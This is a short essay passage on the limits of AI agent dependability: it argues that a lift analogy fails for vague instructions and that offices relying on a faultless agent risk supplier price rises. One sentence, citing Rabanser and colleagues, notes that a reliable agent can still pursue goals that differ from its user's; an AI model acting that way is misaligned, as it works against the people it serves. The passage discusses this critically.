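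The comparison with a lift is limited because a passenger chooses the floor, whereas an agent given a vague instruction makes choices that have no correct answer, such as whether to keep a loyal supplier who charges slightly more. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated and still pursue goals that differ from its user's.

Dependability also does not protect an office from the company that supplies its agent. An office with a faultless agent would probably keep no staff who could do the work themselves, so the supplier could double its price and the office would have to pay.
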